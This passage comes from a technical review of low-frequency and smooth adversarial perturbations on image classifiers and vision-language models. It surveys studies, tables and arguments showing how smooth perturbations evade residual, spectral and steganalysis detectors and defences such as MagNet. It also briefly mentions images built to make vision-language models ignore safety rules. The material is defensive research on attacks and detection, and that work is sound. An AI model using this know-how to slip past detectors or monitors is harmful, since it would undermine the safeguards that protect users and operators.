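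This advantage helps attackers who can see only a model's answers and have to search by trial and error. For one such attack, restricting the search to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether the benefit came from the low frequencies themselves or just from a smaller search space. They restricted a momentum-based variant of PGD to low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT waves, keeping the same number of waves each time (18% of the total in a typical setting). On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255 for attacks that accept any wrong label, the low frequencies always outperformed the other three choices, so a smaller search space alone does not explain the benefit.

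The unrestricted attack did even better than the low-frequency attack on an undefended network, and limiting attacks to low frequencies did not help them transfer from one undefended model to another. Low frequencies are therefore one of several ranges where undefended models are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues report that the low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255, although they rarely changed what a person would recognize in the picture. Maiya and colleagues describe their low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets, where they used 4/255, as imperceptible.

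On CIFAR-10, high frequencies do seem to be the main weakness of ordinary models. When Maiya and colleagues restricted PGD to one frequency at a time, attacks at higher frequencies were more successful. They also trained networks on images missing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 networks can apparently learn most of what they need from finer detail, which may explain the weakness.

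Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that the sign step in the single-frequency attacks put some high frequencies back into their L-infinity perturbations. Their L2 perturbations avoid this problem, but they used these only to check the networks' response to each frequency and did not repeat the single-frequency attacks.

Work since 2025 extends the evidence to models that handle both images and text. *Same Answer, Different Representations* used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to attack Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions about images.

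| Frequencies allowed | Attack success rate | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The success rates show no sign that the model is safer at low frequencies. With 400 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between the rows could be due to chance. The last column is a weaker measure because an attack can also change a wrong answer into a right one. It also has to be compared with the effect of random noise, which changed about half of the answers in every frequency band. Ordinary Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% in a separate check of the same model on 100 other images, so something about the band-limited test may have made the answers unusually easy to change.

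Two other recent studies used fixed or random patterns instead of optimised attacks. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which frequencies two InternVL 3 models are most sensitive to, then added equally strong noise in different frequency bands. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the models were most sensitive. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) added DCT patterns to images block by block. In a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained convolutional network, coarse patterns raised the loss most and fine ones raised it less, though the decline was uneven. These perturbations were not entirely smooth, because coarse patterns in separate blocks leave seams at the borders.

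A weaker claim is that models are vulnerable because they rely on high frequencies, even if an attacker can also succeed at other frequencies. Shao and colleagues tested this idea with networks trained both to classify photographs and to match human brain activity. The networks matched to later stages of the visual system were harder to fool. Across these networks and their controls, robustness was lower when more of the perturbation's power was in the top octave (56 to 112 cycles per image), with a rank correlation of −0.81. Robustness was higher when more of the power was between 28 and 56 cycles, with a correlation of 0.98.

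Shao and colleagues then tried to produce these effects directly. They trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs scrambled outside a chosen frequency band. Steering networks towards 28 to 56 cycles made them easier to fool, despite the nearly perfect correlation. Steering them towards low frequencies brought modest gains at best, although it changed their frequency profile much more than brain matching had. They conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Moving a network away from high frequencies doesn't remove most of its vulnerability.

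### Where defences protect

The claim about defences is false as well. Several defences worked much better against standard attacks than against low-frequency ones.

Sharma and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on its own and behind each of the four best defences from a 2017 competition, all of which alter the image before the network receives it. One is a trained denoiser, another resizes and pads the image at random, a third shifts and distorts it, and the last applies a median filter. When the attacker could use the network's gradients but ignored the added defence, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. The denoiser, which had won the competition, provided no protection against the low-frequency perturbations.

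Low-frequency perturbations also transferred better to defended models. Those that Sharma and colleagues generated using adversarially trained source models fooled defended and undefended targets about equally often. Low-frequency attacks were no stronger than ordinary attacks against undefended models, so their advantage against defended models came from gaps in the defences.

Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in two simple defences, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. Both stopped the ordinary version of their trial-and-error attack, but the low-frequency version still produced small perturbations. This is plausible because JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail and keeps gradual variation.

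Adversarial training, by contrast, doesn't remove any frequencies. Sharma and colleagues offered two possible explanations for its weakness against low-frequency attacks. Low frequencies might be inherently hard to defend, or the attacks used in training might rarely contain them. Maiya and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. For each dataset, they trained 64 networks, each against attacks at a single frequency, and then attacked every network at every frequency. The networks generally resisted attacks at the frequency they had trained on, including the low ones. Training at middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range than training at low frequencies did.

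Giving low frequencies more weight in adversarial training generally raised robustness on ImageNet and TinyImageNet but lowered accuracy on clean images. Robustness on ImageNet then fell sharply when the low frequencies received 90% of the weight. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply, because high frequencies matter more there.

Studies disagree on whether adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks share the weakness at low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues attacked one and found that limiting the attack to lower frequencies reduced its success rate, from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 waves to 37.0% with the lowest 8 × 8. They concluded that images this small lack the rich spectrum that makes low-frequency attacks effective. But Maiya and colleagues found that such networks were more vulnerable to low frequencies than to high ones, and Chen and colleagues, using band swaps,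 also traced the damage to one such network to low and middle frequencies.

The network misclassified 12.9% of clean images. The unrestricted attack added about 42 points of error to that, and the restricted attack added about 24, more than half as much, using only one sixteenth of the waves. Adversarial training had removed much of the weakness at high frequencies, and a large part of what remained was at low ones. A restricted attack can still be weaker overall because it has fewer options.

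A recent attack suggests that models' uneven protection doesn't depend only on whether a perturbation's frequency is high or low. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) build perturbations from Gabor patterns, which are short wave trains with a position, a direction and a frequency. The patterns overlap, and there are more of them than pixels. The attack limits a weighted total of the patterns' squared strengths instead of the largest pixel change, and it doesn't select a frequency band in advance. The table gives average success rates for perturbations made for one model and tested on another. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

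| Dataset and target models | Gabor attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.5% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 96.5% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1% | 44.4% |

On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded about half as often between defended models as between ordinary ones, while the Gabor attack succeeded only about an eighth less often. There was no such contrast on ImageNet, and the averages cover different pairs of models.

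The perturbations may also differ in size. Kouni and colleagues gave the two attacks equal volumes of allowed perturbations, which is not the same as an equal limit on each pixel. The Gabor attack's set is an ellipsoid that can extend much further in some directions than in others, and each step of the attack favours the long directions. Some of the Gabor attack's lead could therefore come from larger changes. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 norm and reporting the results by frequency would show how much protection these defences lose against structured perturbations.

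## How detectors of high-frequency noise work and why smoothness weakens them

A detector has to distinguish the noise in an attacked photograph from the photograph's own fine detail without a clean copy for comparison. Some detectors blur the image and check what changes. Others learn what the Fourier spectra of attacked images look like, or test how well each pixel fits its neighbours. These methods can work very well on large, grainy perturbations. Smooth perturbations still leave some of the evidence these methods use, but much less of it.

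### Blurring the input and comparing

The most direct method subtracts a denoised copy from the image and examines the residual. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) uses this method against attacks that change one small rectangle of a CIFAR-10 image. The denoiser describes the image with wavelets, which are short wave patterns of several sizes, and shrinks the weak ones. Most of the noise ends up in the residual, along with some of the image's edges. A small neural network then classifies the residual as clean or attacked. The network was also trained on clean images with random noise, so that it would not learn to flag any noise as an attack.

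The AUC was 0.934 against PGD patches with a budget of 8/255, 0.982 at 16/255 and above 0.999 at 64/255. At the smallest budget, catching 95% of the attacks meant flagging about 26% of the clean images. Arvinte and colleagues expected attackers to try smooth patches, but argued that such patches have fewer adjustable patterns and would succeed less often. This is plausible for their patches, which were only 4 to 8 pixels wide and had little room for slowly varying patterns, but an attack on a whole photograph has far more room.

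Other detectors compare the model's answers before and after smoothing. In the method of Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \|p(x) - p(s(x))\|_1$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities, $s(x)$ is the smoothed image, and the norm adds up the absolute differences. Suppose a model gives an attacked photograph of a dog a 5% chance of being a dog and a 95% chance of being a cat. After smoothing, the figures are 85% and 15%. The score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, close to the maximum of 2. A clean photograph should get nearly the same answer both times and score close to zero.

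Xu and colleagues combined several filters and used the largest of their scores. One was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and another rounded colours to fewer levels. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean training images scored above it. On ImageNet, the combined detector detected 91.5% and 100% of the images from two versions of the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 43% from the fast gradient sign method and 64% from an iterative attack similar to PGD.

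The size of the perturbations probably explains much of this difference. The one-step and iterative perturbations had mean L2 norms of 3.0 and 1.4, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 for the Carlini–Wagner attacks. After the lighter of two median filters, the network classified only 22% and 28% of the one-step and iterative images correctly, but more than 80% of the Carlini–Wagner images. When smoothing fails to restore the correct label, the network may give the same wrong label before and after smoothing, which leaves no change in label for the detector to pick up.

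Later, simpler detectors use the same principle. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) flags an image if denoising changes its predicted label. It rounds colours more coarsely in simple images than in complex ones, and blurs only the complex ones, since blurring a handwritten digit can destroy it. It caught 95% of about 21,700 adversarial images, and 97.8% of the images it flagged were adversarial. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) applies a Gaussian low-pass filter to inputs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It compares CLIP's internal representations of the original and filtered images, and treats the original as attacked if they differ too much.

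A smooth perturbation weakens all of these comparisons because blurring leaves it mostly intact. If the model mistakes the dog for a cat both before and after smoothing, the score stays near zero.

Much of a smooth perturbation can survive colour rounding, even though rounding doesn't target fine patterns. With 4 bits per colour, the levels are 17 apart on a scale of 0 to 255. A smooth perturbation that adds 4 levels to a textured area raises about 4 in 17 of its pixels by a full step and leaves the rest unchanged, so the area's average brightness still rises by about 4 levels. This may be why the low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues got past this defence.

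### Training a classifier on the Fourier spectrum

Residual energy alone is a poor score, even for detecting grainy perturbations. Suppose a photograph's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 and its power follows the inverse-square rule. A blur with a sigma of 1 leaves about 16% of the photograph's variance in the residual. Random grain of 8/255 adds only about 8% to that residual energy, which is far less than the difference in residual energy between a photograph of a forest and one of a beach. Spectral detectors therefore measure each frequency separately and train a classifier to weigh them.

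Harder and colleagues built an early example, SpectralDefense, in 2021. They attacked about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and took the Fourier transform of each colour channel in the clean and attacked versions. This gives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 magnitudes per image. They trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each magnitude by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the image is adversarial. The detector needs no access to the model under attack.

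Harder and colleagues also built a version that applies the Fourier transform to the model's feature maps (the arrays of values its layers compute) and uses the phases instead of the magnitudes. The table gives the AUC of both detectors on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Magnitudes of the image | Phases of the feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step (fast gradient sign) | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.996 |
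| DeepFool | 0.609 | 0.922 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.561 | 0.933 |

The image-based detector also worked on attacks similar to the one in its training data. After training on one-step attacks, it had an AUC of 0.975 against PGD.

To find which frequencies matter, Harder and colleagues trained the image-based detector on one quarter of the spectrum at a time. Against an iterative attack, the AUC was 0.538 for the quarter they call lowest, 0.980 and 0.985 for the middle two, and 0.590 for the quarter they call highest. They concluded that adversarial attacks are a mid-frequency issue. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) also describes standard attacks as altering medium frequencies.

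The numbering of the waves suggests another interpretation, that the detector's success against iterative attacks comes mostly from fine noise. In Harder and colleagues' formula, the wave number runs from 0 to 31, and waves $k$ and $32-k$ have the same frequency. The finest pattern is therefore number 16, in the middle, and the last quarter contains low-frequency waves. If the four quarters follow this numbering, the two that worked contain the high frequencies. The results are nearly symmetric about the middle, which supports this interpretation.

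DeepFool's perturbations are rougher than white noise on CIFAR-10, so it probably escaped detection the way the Carlini–Wagner attack did, by keeping them small. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Raval and colleagues, 2021) reports similar difficulty on ImageNet with a neural network that received magnitudes, phases and a map of local randomness. The paper's signal-to-noise ratios for ten sample images imply the typical changes below.

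| Attack on ImageNet | Typical change per value | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 7.5/255 | 98.8% |
| PGD | 2.5/255 | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.7/255 | 51.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7/255 | 50.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. An attacker could therefore evade these detectors with a rough perturbation, as long as it was small enough.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) applied the image-based method to AutoAttack, the set of strong attacks used in the comparison with Gabor patterns. At a budget of 8/255, the paper reported that the detector flagged 100% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. These rates don't include false alarms, but the paper also reported F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms. If the test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the F1 scores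 imply the false positive rates in the last column.

| Images | Budget | Attack success | True positive rate | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

On ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, the detector was no better than chance, although the attack succeeded almost every time. Even at 8/255, it would have flagged more than a quarter of the clean photographs. A version that used the model's feature maps did much better at 8/255, with an implied false positive rate of about 5%.

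A recent successor, *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses far fewer measurements, reducing each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe the spectrum, including the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies. Another 39 describe how brightness changes between nearby pixels, mostly by counting the directions of the changes. The remaining three measure edges, texture and the image's distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

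FeatureLens used a classifier built from many small decision trees and reached at least 99.5% accuracy on each of four kinds of attack when the training and test attacks matched. When they differed, mean accuracy ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the training attack. Accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images was 99.7%, which is surprising because the earlier spectral detectors were close to chance. To interpret this result, we would need to know how large those perturbations were and whether the clean and attacked images went through the same resizing and compression, since a classifier can also learn differences in processing.

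Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial perturbations shift these features measurably. Their lower bound on the squared shift is the sum of the squared changes in high-frequency energy and in the randomness of the gradients. But the proof sets no minimum for either change, so a smooth perturbation could leave both close to zero. Their experiments covered standard attacks and images designed to make vision-language models ignore their safety rules, but no attacks designed to be smooth.

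### Steganalysis

Steganography hides messages in images by making small changes to pixels, and steganalysis tries to detect those changes. Steganalysis relies on neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually being similar. For example, in a row of pixels with brightness 100, 101, 102 and 103, the differences between neighbours are 1, 1 and 1. Noise that alternately adds and subtracts 2 turns the row into 102, 99, 104 and 101, and the differences become −3, 5 and −3. Adding 2 to every pixel would leave the differences unchanged.

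Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied two standard sets of such statistics. The smaller set, SPAM, estimates the probability of each step given the two before it. It covers only steps from −3 to 3, so there are 7³ = 343 possible sequences of three. Estimating these probabilities once for rows and columns and once for diagonals gives 686 features.

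The Spatial Rich Model is much larger, with 34,671 features. To compute them, it predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 different ways, subtracts the prediction from the true value, rounds the residuals and counts the combinations that occur in groups of four neighbours. Simple linear classifiers, each using a random subset of the features, then vote on whether the image is clean.

On ImageNet, the Spatial Rich Model correctly classified about 98% of both clean and attacked images for one-step attacks with a budget of only 2/255. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it correctly classified 88% of clean images and 91% of attacked ones. Liu and colleagues raised these figures to 92% and 93% by giving more weight to pixels that the attack was likely to change. They estimated which pixels those were by running the attack, so the improvement depends on knowing which attack to expect.

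These results are much better than those of Shah and colleagues on the same kind of attack. The richer statistics probably helped, as did the larger amount of data. Liu and colleagues trained on 25,000 photographs, while Shah and colleagues started from 1,000. Liu and colleagues warn that the method performs less well on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits because the images are too small.

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, used just one predictor, which makes it easier to see what such a detector misses. It estimates each pixel as half the sum of its four direct neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four diagonal ones. For a wave with frequencies $f_r$ down the columns and $f_c$ along the rows, the share of the amplitude left after subtracting the estimate is

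$$\big(1-\cos 2\pi f_r\big)\big(1-\cos 2\pi f_c\big)$$

A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels in both directions keeps its full amplitude, while one that repeats every 32 pixels in both directions keeps less than 0.04%. Exactly horizontal or vertical stripes disappear, however fine they are, because one of the two factors is zero.

Schöttle and colleagues tested this detector on handwritten digits, with the threshold set high enough that it flagged no clean images. With a PGD budget of 0.3, it caught every attack on an ordinary network but only 4.7% of attacks on an adversarially trained one. They attribute the difference to how the attacks changed pixels. Attacks on the adversarially trained network changed them more uniformly, so the pixels stayed closer to the detector's prediction. They also write that the method can't reliably detect changes to large connected areas. Spatial coherence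 alone can therefore make a perturbation harder to detect, even if it has sharp edges.

### The band-energy argument

The case for smoothness as a way past these detectors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector's score depends on the energy in a band of high frequencies.
2. Smoothing removes the perturbation's energy from that band.
3. The smoothed perturbation still fools the model without growing so much that it fills the band again.
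4. The score therefore returns to about its value for the clean image.

If a residual detector uses a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 1, the blur formula from earlier shows that 71% of the amplitude of a wave with a 4-pixel period remains in the residual, compared with 1.9% for a wave with a 32-pixel period. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so when the two waves have equal amplitude, the 4-pixel wave leaves about 1,400 times as much energy in the residual. An attacker would have to give the 32-pixel wave 37 times the amplitude of the 4-pixel wave for it to leave as much energy.

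*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) uses a photograph of peppers to test a detector that measures how sharply brightness changes from place to place. Adding a slow wave with the same maximum change as the attacks left the score at 0.99 times its value for the clean photograph. This supports the claim that smoothness weakens this detector, though the test used only one photograph. The wave was a fixed pattern, so the test doesn't address whether a smooth perturbation can fool the model.

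The attacks described earlier support that part of the argument. SmoothFool and the low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues both fooled ImageNet networks almost every time, with perturbations less than twice as long as those of unrestricted attacks. That increase is far smaller than the factor of 37 above.

The argument is weaker for attacks that only partly remove the fine detail. Taking the sign of a smoothed gradient creates hard edges, and clipping can copy the photograph's texture into the perturbation. Both put energy back into the high-frequency band, so an attack that uses Gaussian smoothing can still leave a clear residual.

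The premise about the detector also depends on its design and training. A wider blur catches more slow patterns, and a sigma of 4 reduces the factor of 1,400 to about 14. But the residual then contains about 45% of the photograph's variance instead of 16%, and much of the added variance is ordinary shading. A spectral classifier could also learn to use low frequencies if its training data included smooth attacks, but it is unlikely to do so if trained only on grainy ones.

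Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar weakness. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that many image generators leave spectral patterns that are unusual in photographs, but that a small change to one type of generator removed those patterns and defeated the detectors. Genuine fine detail can also cause false alarms. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* points out that software for enlarging photographs adds high-frequency content by design, so a detector for such images must separate legitimate detail from malicious detail.

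### How much evidence remains

A residual detector discards most of the low-frequency evidence of a perturbation. A better detector would keep that evidence and account for the strength of the image's own content at the same frequencies. Signal detection theory gives the best performance any detector could achieve in a simplified case. The calculation below illustrates that case using invented photographs rather than measurements from a real detector.

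Suppose the clean images are Gaussian noise with a known average power $N(k,l)$ at each frequency, and the detector knows exactly which perturbation to look for. The best linear detector then weighs each wave of the perturbation by the inverse of the background's power. Its squared signal-to-noise ratio is

$$d^2 = \sum_{k,l}\frac{A(k,l)^2}{N(k,l)}$$

where $A(k,l)$ is the strength of each wave in the perturbation. The number $d$ is the gap between the average scores of clean and attacked images, in standard deviations.

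If the background's power falls as $1/f^2$, then $d^2$ is proportional to the perturbation's energy times $f^2$. Moving the same energy from a 4-pixel to a 32-pixel period lowers the frequency by a factor of 8 and $d^2$ by a factor of 64. If the attacker has to double the amplitude to keep the attack working, the energy rises fourfold, so $d^2$ ends up at 1/16 of its original value. For a perturbation that starts with $d^2 = 64$, the results are as follows.

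| Perturbation | $d^2$ | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-pixel period | 64 | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |
| 32-pixel period, same energy | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 32-pixel period, twice the amplitude | 4 | 0.92 | 37% |

Smoothness has made the perturbation much harder to detect, but not undetectable. The loss is also far smaller than the factor of 1,400 for the residual detector, most of which arose because that detector discards slow waves regardless of how useful they are.

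The factor of 64 depends heavily on the slope of the background's power spectrum. Over the range given earlier for natural scenes, from $f^{-1.6}$ to $f^{-3.2}$, the same move would reduce $d^2$ by a factor of 28 to about 780. Smooth perturbations should therefore be easier to hide in images with steep spectra, such as mammograms, than in photographs full of fine foliage.

A real detector isn't given the exact perturbation. Suppose it is given only the octave the attacker used, and measures the total power there. Under the inverse-square rule, every octave of the background has the same total power, so equal perturbations raise it by the same proportion. But the slow octave contains 64 times fewer waves, so its total varies about 8 times more by chance. The gap $d$ therefore falls 8-fold, as it did for the detector given the exact perturbation. Here, however, $d$ grows with the perturbation's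 energy instead of its amplitude, so doubling the amplitude multiplies $d$ by four instead of two. The slow perturbation then has half the $d$ of the fine one, compared with a quarter for the earlier detector.

This calculation probably overstates how easy slow perturbations are to catch. It assumes that every clean image has the same spectrum, but real scenes differ in how much slow shading they contain. A detector of fine noise can also check regions that should have almost no fine detail, such as a clear sky, but this helps less with slow perturbations because slow shading is common even in those regions.

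### Phase, activations and meaning

Smoothness can also help hide a perturbation from a detector that uses phase, which describes where each wave's peaks lie, although the band-energy argument doesn't apply directly. A perturbation that adds a wave a tenth as strong as the photograph's wave at the same frequency can shift the phase by at most about 6 degrees. The photograph's slow waves are usually strong, so a smooth perturbation shifts their phases only a little. Grain can easily scramble the phases of fine waves because those waves are weak.

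Detectors that use only an image's phases have had mixed results against ordinary attacks. Harder and colleagues' logistic regression on phases scored between 50% and 53% on CIFAR-10 for all five attacks. On ImageNet, Shah and colleagues' neural network used phases alone to detect one-step attacks with 93.4% accuracy, but it was at chance against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Some of the difference may arise because a network can compare the phases of neighbouring waves, while a logistic regression weighs each phase separately.

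The model's activations are a more promising source of evidence. Even a smooth perturbation has to change the values in the model's last layers to change the label. Harder and colleagues found that DeepFool attacks became easier to detect deeper in the network, with the AUC for Fourier magnitudes rising from 0.621 for the first layers to 0.948 for the last. This suggests that a perturbation too weak to detect in the image can become detectable as the network processes it.

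A detector still has to distinguish those activations from the ones that a genuine image of the wrong class would produce. It may also learn patterns specific to one attack. When Harder and colleagues trained a detector on the magnitudes of feature maps from Carlini–Wagner attacks and tested it on DeepFool, the AUC was 0.331, well below chance. The version that used phases scored 0.909 in the same test.

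A detector can also check whether the predicted label makes sense. For instance, if a camera system classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the octagonal outline contradicts the label even if the perturbation is smooth. The check fails only if the perturbation also causes an error in the component that recognises the outline.

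## What has been measured: detection of smooth and coherent perturbations

To test whether smoothness hides an attack, a study must fool a model with smooth perturbations, run a detector on the attacked images and report how many it flagged at a known false positive rate. Few studies do all three. Much of the evidence comes from defences that repair images as well as rejecting them, or from detectors tested on attacks that are only partly smooth.

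### SmoothFool under defences

In 2019, Dabouei and colleagues used SmoothFool and several older methods to attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how often each attack still worked with a defence in place. The attacks used no knowledge of the defences.

One of these defences, MagNet, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images rebuilds ordinary images well and strange ones badly. MagNet rejects an image if the rebuilt copy differs too much from the original, and otherwise passes the copy to the classifier.

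The table gives fooling rates, the share of correctly classified images whose label the attack changed. The colour-shift attack tries up to 100 random changes of hue and saturation.

| Defence | Standard iterative attack | DeepFool | Colour shift | Smooth, σ = 1 | Smooth, σ = 3 | Smooth, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 10.7% | 8.9% | 25.1% | 46.4% | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Trained denoiser | 9.3% | 11.2% | 46.9% | 43.7% | 57.2% | 66.2% |
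| Adversarial training with PGD | 21.0% | 12.3% | 61.4% | 57.2% | 67.3% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial training with SmoothFool, σ = 1 | 22.8% | 37.2% | 21.0% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 53.4% |

Even the least smooth SmoothFool perturbations got past MagNet more than four times as often as the standard iterative attack. The success rate rose with sigma under every defence except MagNet, where it fell between sigma values of 3 and 5. Dabouei and colleagues attribute this fall to perturbation size, because a smoother perturbation has to be larger to change the label, and a large enough change moves the image away from the natural images that MagNet has learned. They explain the colour-shift attack's low success against MagNet in a similar way. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require varying size and smoothness separately.

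Perturbation size also complicates the comparison with the older attacks. DeepFool moves images only just across the decision boundary, so almost any change to the image or the network can move them back. SmoothFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were at least twice as large, which probably explains some of its advantage over DeepFool.

A fooling rate also differs from an alarm rate. Although 46.4% of the attacks succeeded against MagNet, it didn't necessarily flag the other 53.6%. It may have let many of them through and rebuilt them well enough for the classifier to recover the right label. The difference matters for a safety monitor that has to slow a car when something is wrong, because an attack corrected this way raises no alarm. The fooling rates also don't measure how many clean images MagNet rejected.

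The last row of the table gives the results of training on smooth attacks. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, training on SmoothFool examples with a sigma of 1 lowered the fooling rate by 46 percentage points for attacks of the same smoothness, but by only 24 points at a sigma of 3 and 19 points at 5. It also tripled DeepFool's success rate. Dabouei and colleagues conclude that the frequencies in the training attacks matter, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues' later finding that networks are robust mainly to perturbations at the frequencies they were trained on.

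The large gain against colour shifts does not contradict this, because the colour-shift perturbation was rougher than the smooth attacks that this training handled badly. Changing the hue alters red, green and blue by amounts that depend on each pixel's colour, so the perturbation copies some of the photograph's detail. After a blur with a sigma of 1, about 17% of its energy remained in the residual, compared with about 6% for SmoothFool with a sigma of 2.

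### Detectors tested on unfamiliar attacks

A detector trained on one attack can still catch another if the two leave similar evidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, using a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They left CLIP unchanged and trained the text prompts for "clean" and "adversarial" and a small network that adjusts CLIP's image features. For each of eight attacks on photographs of faces, they trained the detector on that attack and tested it on all eight.

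One of the eight was Dong and colleagues' attack, which blurs the gradient before taking its sign. The detector, trained only on one-step attacks, correctly classified 98.4% of the images in the smoothed-gradient test. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for clean and attacked images, was 94.4%. Together, these figures imply that about 93% of the test images were attacked. If every test used the same clean images, the detector missed about 2% of the smoothed-gradient attacks and wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean images. The hardest attack to detect was TIPIM, which is designed to hide people's identities from face recognition. The detector missed about 6% of those images.

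These are strong results, but the smoothed-gradient perturbations may not have been smooth, because the sign step gives them hard edges. Suppose the gradient resembles white noise and the attack blurs it with a sigma of 2. A one-pixel blur would then leave about 2% of the pattern's energy in the residual before the sign step and about 16% after it. At a budget of 5/255, the residual after the sign step has a typical size of about 2/255, which may well be enough for a detector of fine detail. The test suggests that this detector can catch coherent perturbations with sharp edges, but doesn't settle whether it can catch smooth ones.

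Doubling the budget from 5/255 to 10/255 raised the same detector's accuracy on TIPIM from 94.5% to 99.7%, but its accuracy on the smoothed-gradient attack stayed at about 98%. The remaining misses may therefore depend more on the shape of those perturbations than on their strength. Training the detector on the smoothed-gradient attack raised its accuracy on that attack to 99.8%, so more varied training data can help.

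The images may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues say the clean faces came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but also that they attacked images from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version. If the two groups had different sources, the detector could have learned to recognise differences in image quality. Those differences can't fully explain the detector's results, because they would have made all eight attacks about equally easy to detect. The training also blurred images at random, which may have stopped the detector from relying too much on the finest detail.

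An earlier detector did less well on coherent changes. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes images using Krawtchouk polynomials, wave-like patterns that can concentrate on a chosen part of the image. A global Fourier transform shows which frequencies are present but not directly where they are. Krawtchouk polynomials give some information about both, so a detector using them could notice fine noise in a region that should be smooth. The results then go to a standard classifier.

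In tests on handwritten digits, this detector caught nearly every image from the one-step attack and PGD, whichever of the other attacks it had trained on. It caught only 77% to 79% of the images from Square, a trial-and-error attack that changes the image in uniform blocks. The reported precision implies a false positive rate under 1%. Block-shaped changes have little noise inside them, so the lower detection rate for Square is some evidence that coherence helps an attack avoid detection.

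But the same detector also missed 11% to 23% of the images from FAB, an attack that looks for small perturbations, so coherence is evidently not the only way to escape it. The handwritten digits are also a special case, because their flat backgrounds and sharp outlines make them very different from photographs. On ImageNet, the detector's recall and precision imply false positive rates of about 1% to 24%, depending on the attack and the model under attack, so it would be hard to use even against some ordinary attacks.

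Wang and colleagues write that their method suits "noise-like" perturbations and doesn't apply well to others, such as recolouring. They expect every detector that looks for pixel traces to fail against such changes. Their introduction cites low-frequency attacks as a reason to look beyond high frequencies, but their cross-attack tests didn't include one. The block-shaped attacks that the detector missed suggest it might also struggle with low-frequency ones, but they don't measure this.

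### Changing the pattern while attack success stays fixed

A smooth attack that escapes detection but rarely fools the model poses little threat, so a study isolating the effect of smoothness would have to vary it while keeping the attack's success rate constant. The closest published experiment, by Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, varied coherence instead. They studied both how steganalysis can detect adversarial images and how steganography can hide them.

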